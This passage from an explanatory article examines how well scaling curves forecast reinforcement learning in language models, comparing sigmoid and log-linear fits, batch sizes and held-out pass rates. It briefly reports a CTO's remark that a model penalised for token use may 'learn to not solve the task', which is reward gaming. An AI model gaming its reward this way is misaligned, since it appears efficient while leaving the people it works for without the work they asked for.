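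The gain from 0.52 to 0.61 is therefore specific to one baseline, and other recipes won't necessarily see it. Khatri and colleagues think higher precision helps most with losses like GRPO's and DAPO's, which numerical errors destabilise more easily. They kept higher precision in ScaleRL partly because removing it did hurt Scout.

The early fits also used little data. The team discarded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run, so a typical trial had about 13 to 17 measurements from which to estimate three parameters. The baseline became unstable at around 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10 per cent of its responses were hitting the length limit. Some of the low asymptotes may therefore reflect training that was starting to fail and would have got worse with more compute.

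Batch size, response length and model size had clearer effects in the longer runs.

| Run | Asymptote $A$ | Exponent $B$ | Midpoint (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL, 768 rollouts per step | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| 512 rollouts per step | 0.605 | 1.77 | 2,818 |
| 2,048 rollouts per step | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Length limit of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
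| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

Larger batches and longer responses both raised the asymptote but made the midpoint much later. The larger model had the highest asymptote, with a midpoint only moderately later than the standard run's, and it passed the 8-billion-parameter model's best result with a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute. Splitting the same batch into more problems with fewer rollouts each, or the reverse, made little difference. Asymptotes ranged from 0.585 with 8 rollouts per problem to 0.610 with 16, without a steady trend.

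Some losses were also more sensitive to their settings than others. With DAPO, the asymptote rose and then fell as the upper clipping limit increased. For CISPO, caps of 4, 5 and 8 gave almost the same results. GSPO also tolerated a range of settings once the team had found the right order of magnitude, but several of its runs suddenly diverged. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint worked for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for Scout.

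### How the winner of a short trial can lose

A recipe that improves quickly can have a lower asymptote than one that improves slowly, so their curves cross. The next table applies the fitted values for two batch sizes to a model that starts at 0.30.

| GPU-hours | 768 rollouts per step | 2,048 rollouts per step |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 16,000 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 50,000 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
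| 100,000 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The curves cross at about 38,000 GPU-hours. A developer who compared the two after 16,000 GPU-hours would see the smaller batch ahead by 7 points and choose it, but would end up with the worse model after 100,000.

Comparing fitted asymptotes instead of current scores can avoid this mistake, but only if the trial runs long enough. Far below the midpoint, the formula reduces to

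$$R\approx R_0+(A-R_0)\left(\frac{C}{C_{\text{mid}}}\right)^B,$$

and many pairs of asymptote and midpoint produce almost the same curve. Take two recipes that start at 0.30 with $B=1$. One has an asymptote of 0.61 and a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours, and the other has 0.92 and 20,000. After 1,000 GPU-hours their pass rates are 0.328 and 0.330, a difference far too small to detect. The data can separate them only after at least one curve has begun to bend.

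Reflection penalised its model Beam for using unnecessary tokens, a choice that may look bad in a short run. The company's chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, told Marshall that a model trained this way "naively" will "just learn to not solve the task", since giving up takes fewer tokens than working. With enough reinforcement learning, he said, the model learns to solve the task and stay brief. He gave no training curves, so it is unclear how much training this takes.

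A curve fitted to early scores also cannot be used to predict a collapse. In the comparison of published recipes, the one modelled on DeepSeek's GRPO became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues consider a high share of truncated responses a reliable warning of instability. Runs with the standard batch size usually became unstable when 10 to 15 per cent of responses hit the length limit, whereas ScaleRL kept the figure below 5 per cent for most of training. Entropy did not reliably predict performance. Runs with 768 and 2,048 rollouts per step lost entropy at nearly the same rate per step, but the run with the larger batch did much better on outside tests.

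### Straight lines and bending ones

Other researchers describe progress with a simpler, log-linear curve,

$$R(C)=R_0+b\,\log(C/C_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $b$ is the slope and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is the compute at which the line passes through the starting score. Every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. This can't continue forever, because a pass rate can't exceed 1, but the middle of a sigmoid looks much the same. If $q$ is the fraction of the total gain made so far, the sigmoid's slope against the logarithm of compute is $(A-R_0)\,B\,q(1-q)$. The factor $q(1-q)$ is 0.25 at the midpoint and still 0.21 when the model has made 30 or 70 per cent of its gain, so the curve is nearly straight in between.

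In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues tested both curves by fitting them to the first 200 steps of two runs with Qwen3-14B-Base, then continuing the runs to step 350. One run trained on mathematics and the other on mathematics with some programming. Later steps used more compute because responses had grown longer, so the extra 150 steps nearly doubled the total. Unlike Khatri and colleagues, they measured the scores on outside benchmarks.

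Over the first 200 steps, the sigmoid and the straight line were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. The choice of curve makes a large difference even when compute only doubles. For the mixed run on AIME 2024, the two fitted curves give scores of about 0.44 and 0.45 after 4,200 GPU-hours. At 8,400 GPU-hours, the sigmoid gives 0.46 and the straight line gives 0.52, and a developer could not have chosen between them from the early data.

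Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all benchmarks, but more erratic for programming and planning. The fitted asymptotes were even less reliable. For the mathematics run on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the fit gave an asymptote of 1.0 and a midpoint of more than a million GPU-hours, which means the curve had not yet begun to level off. For the mixed run on the same test, the asymptote was 0.485 with compute measured in GPU-hours and 0.380 with compute measured in training steps. The corresponding asymptotes for that run on AIME 2024 were closer, at 0.466 and 0.458. Cheng and colleagues warn against reading these numbers as long-run ceilings.

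They also derive both curves from their model of how training shifts probability between strategies. The derivation covers a single training problem and assumes that the language model has stopped improving at carrying out each strategy before the fit begins. It shows only that the curves are good approximations over a limited range. The error grows with the square of the range's width and can reach several percentage points when the probability of choosing a valid strategy goes from 0.65 to 0.95. The derivation therefore explains why both curves fit well, but it does not justify extrapolating either one far beyond the data.

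Companies have mostly reported log-linear gains, which form a straight line when compute or training time is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a training recipe that "sustains long, log-linear performance improvement". Cheng and colleagues cite Meta's report of log-linear gains in training scores for its model Muse Spark. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also said that performance climbs log-linearly with training time. Reflection reported that Beam's capabilities improved as compute increased, "with no sign of a plateau".

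These reports are consistent with ScaleRL's sigmoid. A run that stops near the curve's midpoint shows no plateau. Commercial runs also differ from the setting the formula assumes, one model trained on a fixed set of data. Beam trained on software engineering, web search, mathematics and several other kinds of task. If each kind follows its own sigmoid and the midpoints are spread out, some curves are still rising while others flatten, and their average can stay close to a straight line for a long time. Adding new tasks during training would keep it close to straight for even longer.

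Large gains take a lot of compute even when the trend is a straight line on this scale. If each doubling of compute adds 4 points, a gain of 16 points takes 16 times the compute. SemiAnalysis calls scaling of this kind "enormously expensive". For Beam, one more doubling would take another 7.1 million GPU-hours.

### Longer forecasts in other settings

Pre-training allows much longer forecasts. Reflection trained models with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters (those used for each token) and fitted a curve to their losses on held-out text and code. The finished base model, with 23.4 billion active parameters, matched its predicted performance. The whole range spans four orders of magnitude in compute.

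Reflection also used the ladder to compare changes to the recipe on a common scale. A change has a compute efficiency of 1.2 if, according to the baseline curve, the original recipe would need 20 per cent more compute to reach the same loss. Reflection treated differences of less than 5 per cent as noise and accepted a change only if it helped reliably at several sizes.

ScaleRL forecasts the rest of a run from its beginning, not from a ladder of smaller runs, and a different batch size, length limit or model needs a new fit. Khatri and colleagues leave it to future work to find a law that covers model size, pre-training and data. Progress is also harder to measure in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, because a rollout gives a single right-or-wrong result, while held-out text gives a prediction error for every token.

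The difficulty may not be permanent. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) accurately predicted performance, the best way to divide up the compute and the best training settings for runs with up to 100 times more compute. (The lead author is Zeyu Zheng, not the Chujie Zheng of GSPO.) But the team trained agents on two games, Starpilot and Craftax, not language models. The games generate new levels automatically, so agents can't exhaust a fixed set of problems as a model can with Polaris. The team also measured performance with a variant of Elo, the chess rating system, instead of the average score.

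### What a held-out pass rate leaves out

ScaleRL's 1,000 test problems came from the same collection as its training problems. This makes the curve smooth and the forecast easier to check, but the curve measures only how well the model does on more problems of the same kind. Both sets can also share faults. If 5 per cent of the answer keys are wrong and no response matches them, the pass rate can't exceed 0.95 however good the model becomes, and the missing 5 points would look like the model's limit in a forecast.

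When Khatri and colleagues trained with smaller batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while the pass rate on held-out problems kept rising. A forecast of that pass rate would have been accurate, but relying on it would have meant continuing training that no longer helped elsewhere. In other comparisons, larger batches, longer responses and a larger model improved both measures. The forecasts also held for each subject when the team trained one model on mathematics and code together.

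Other abilities can decline while the curve rises. Qwen improved at mathematics over Cheng and colleagues' 200 steps, but its score for following instructions fell from 66.2 to 59.6 per cent, and its score on HaluEval, a test of spotting false statements, fell from 35.8 to 29.1. In one tool-use task, the model had to request five facts about axolotls. Before training, it made the correct call and stopped. After training, it made the same call, then invented further exchanges with the tool and repeated the request, so the grader marked it wrong. A developer can catch such losses by tracking a separate score for each ability that matters, but these results suggest that those scores will be harder to forecast than the one the model is training on.
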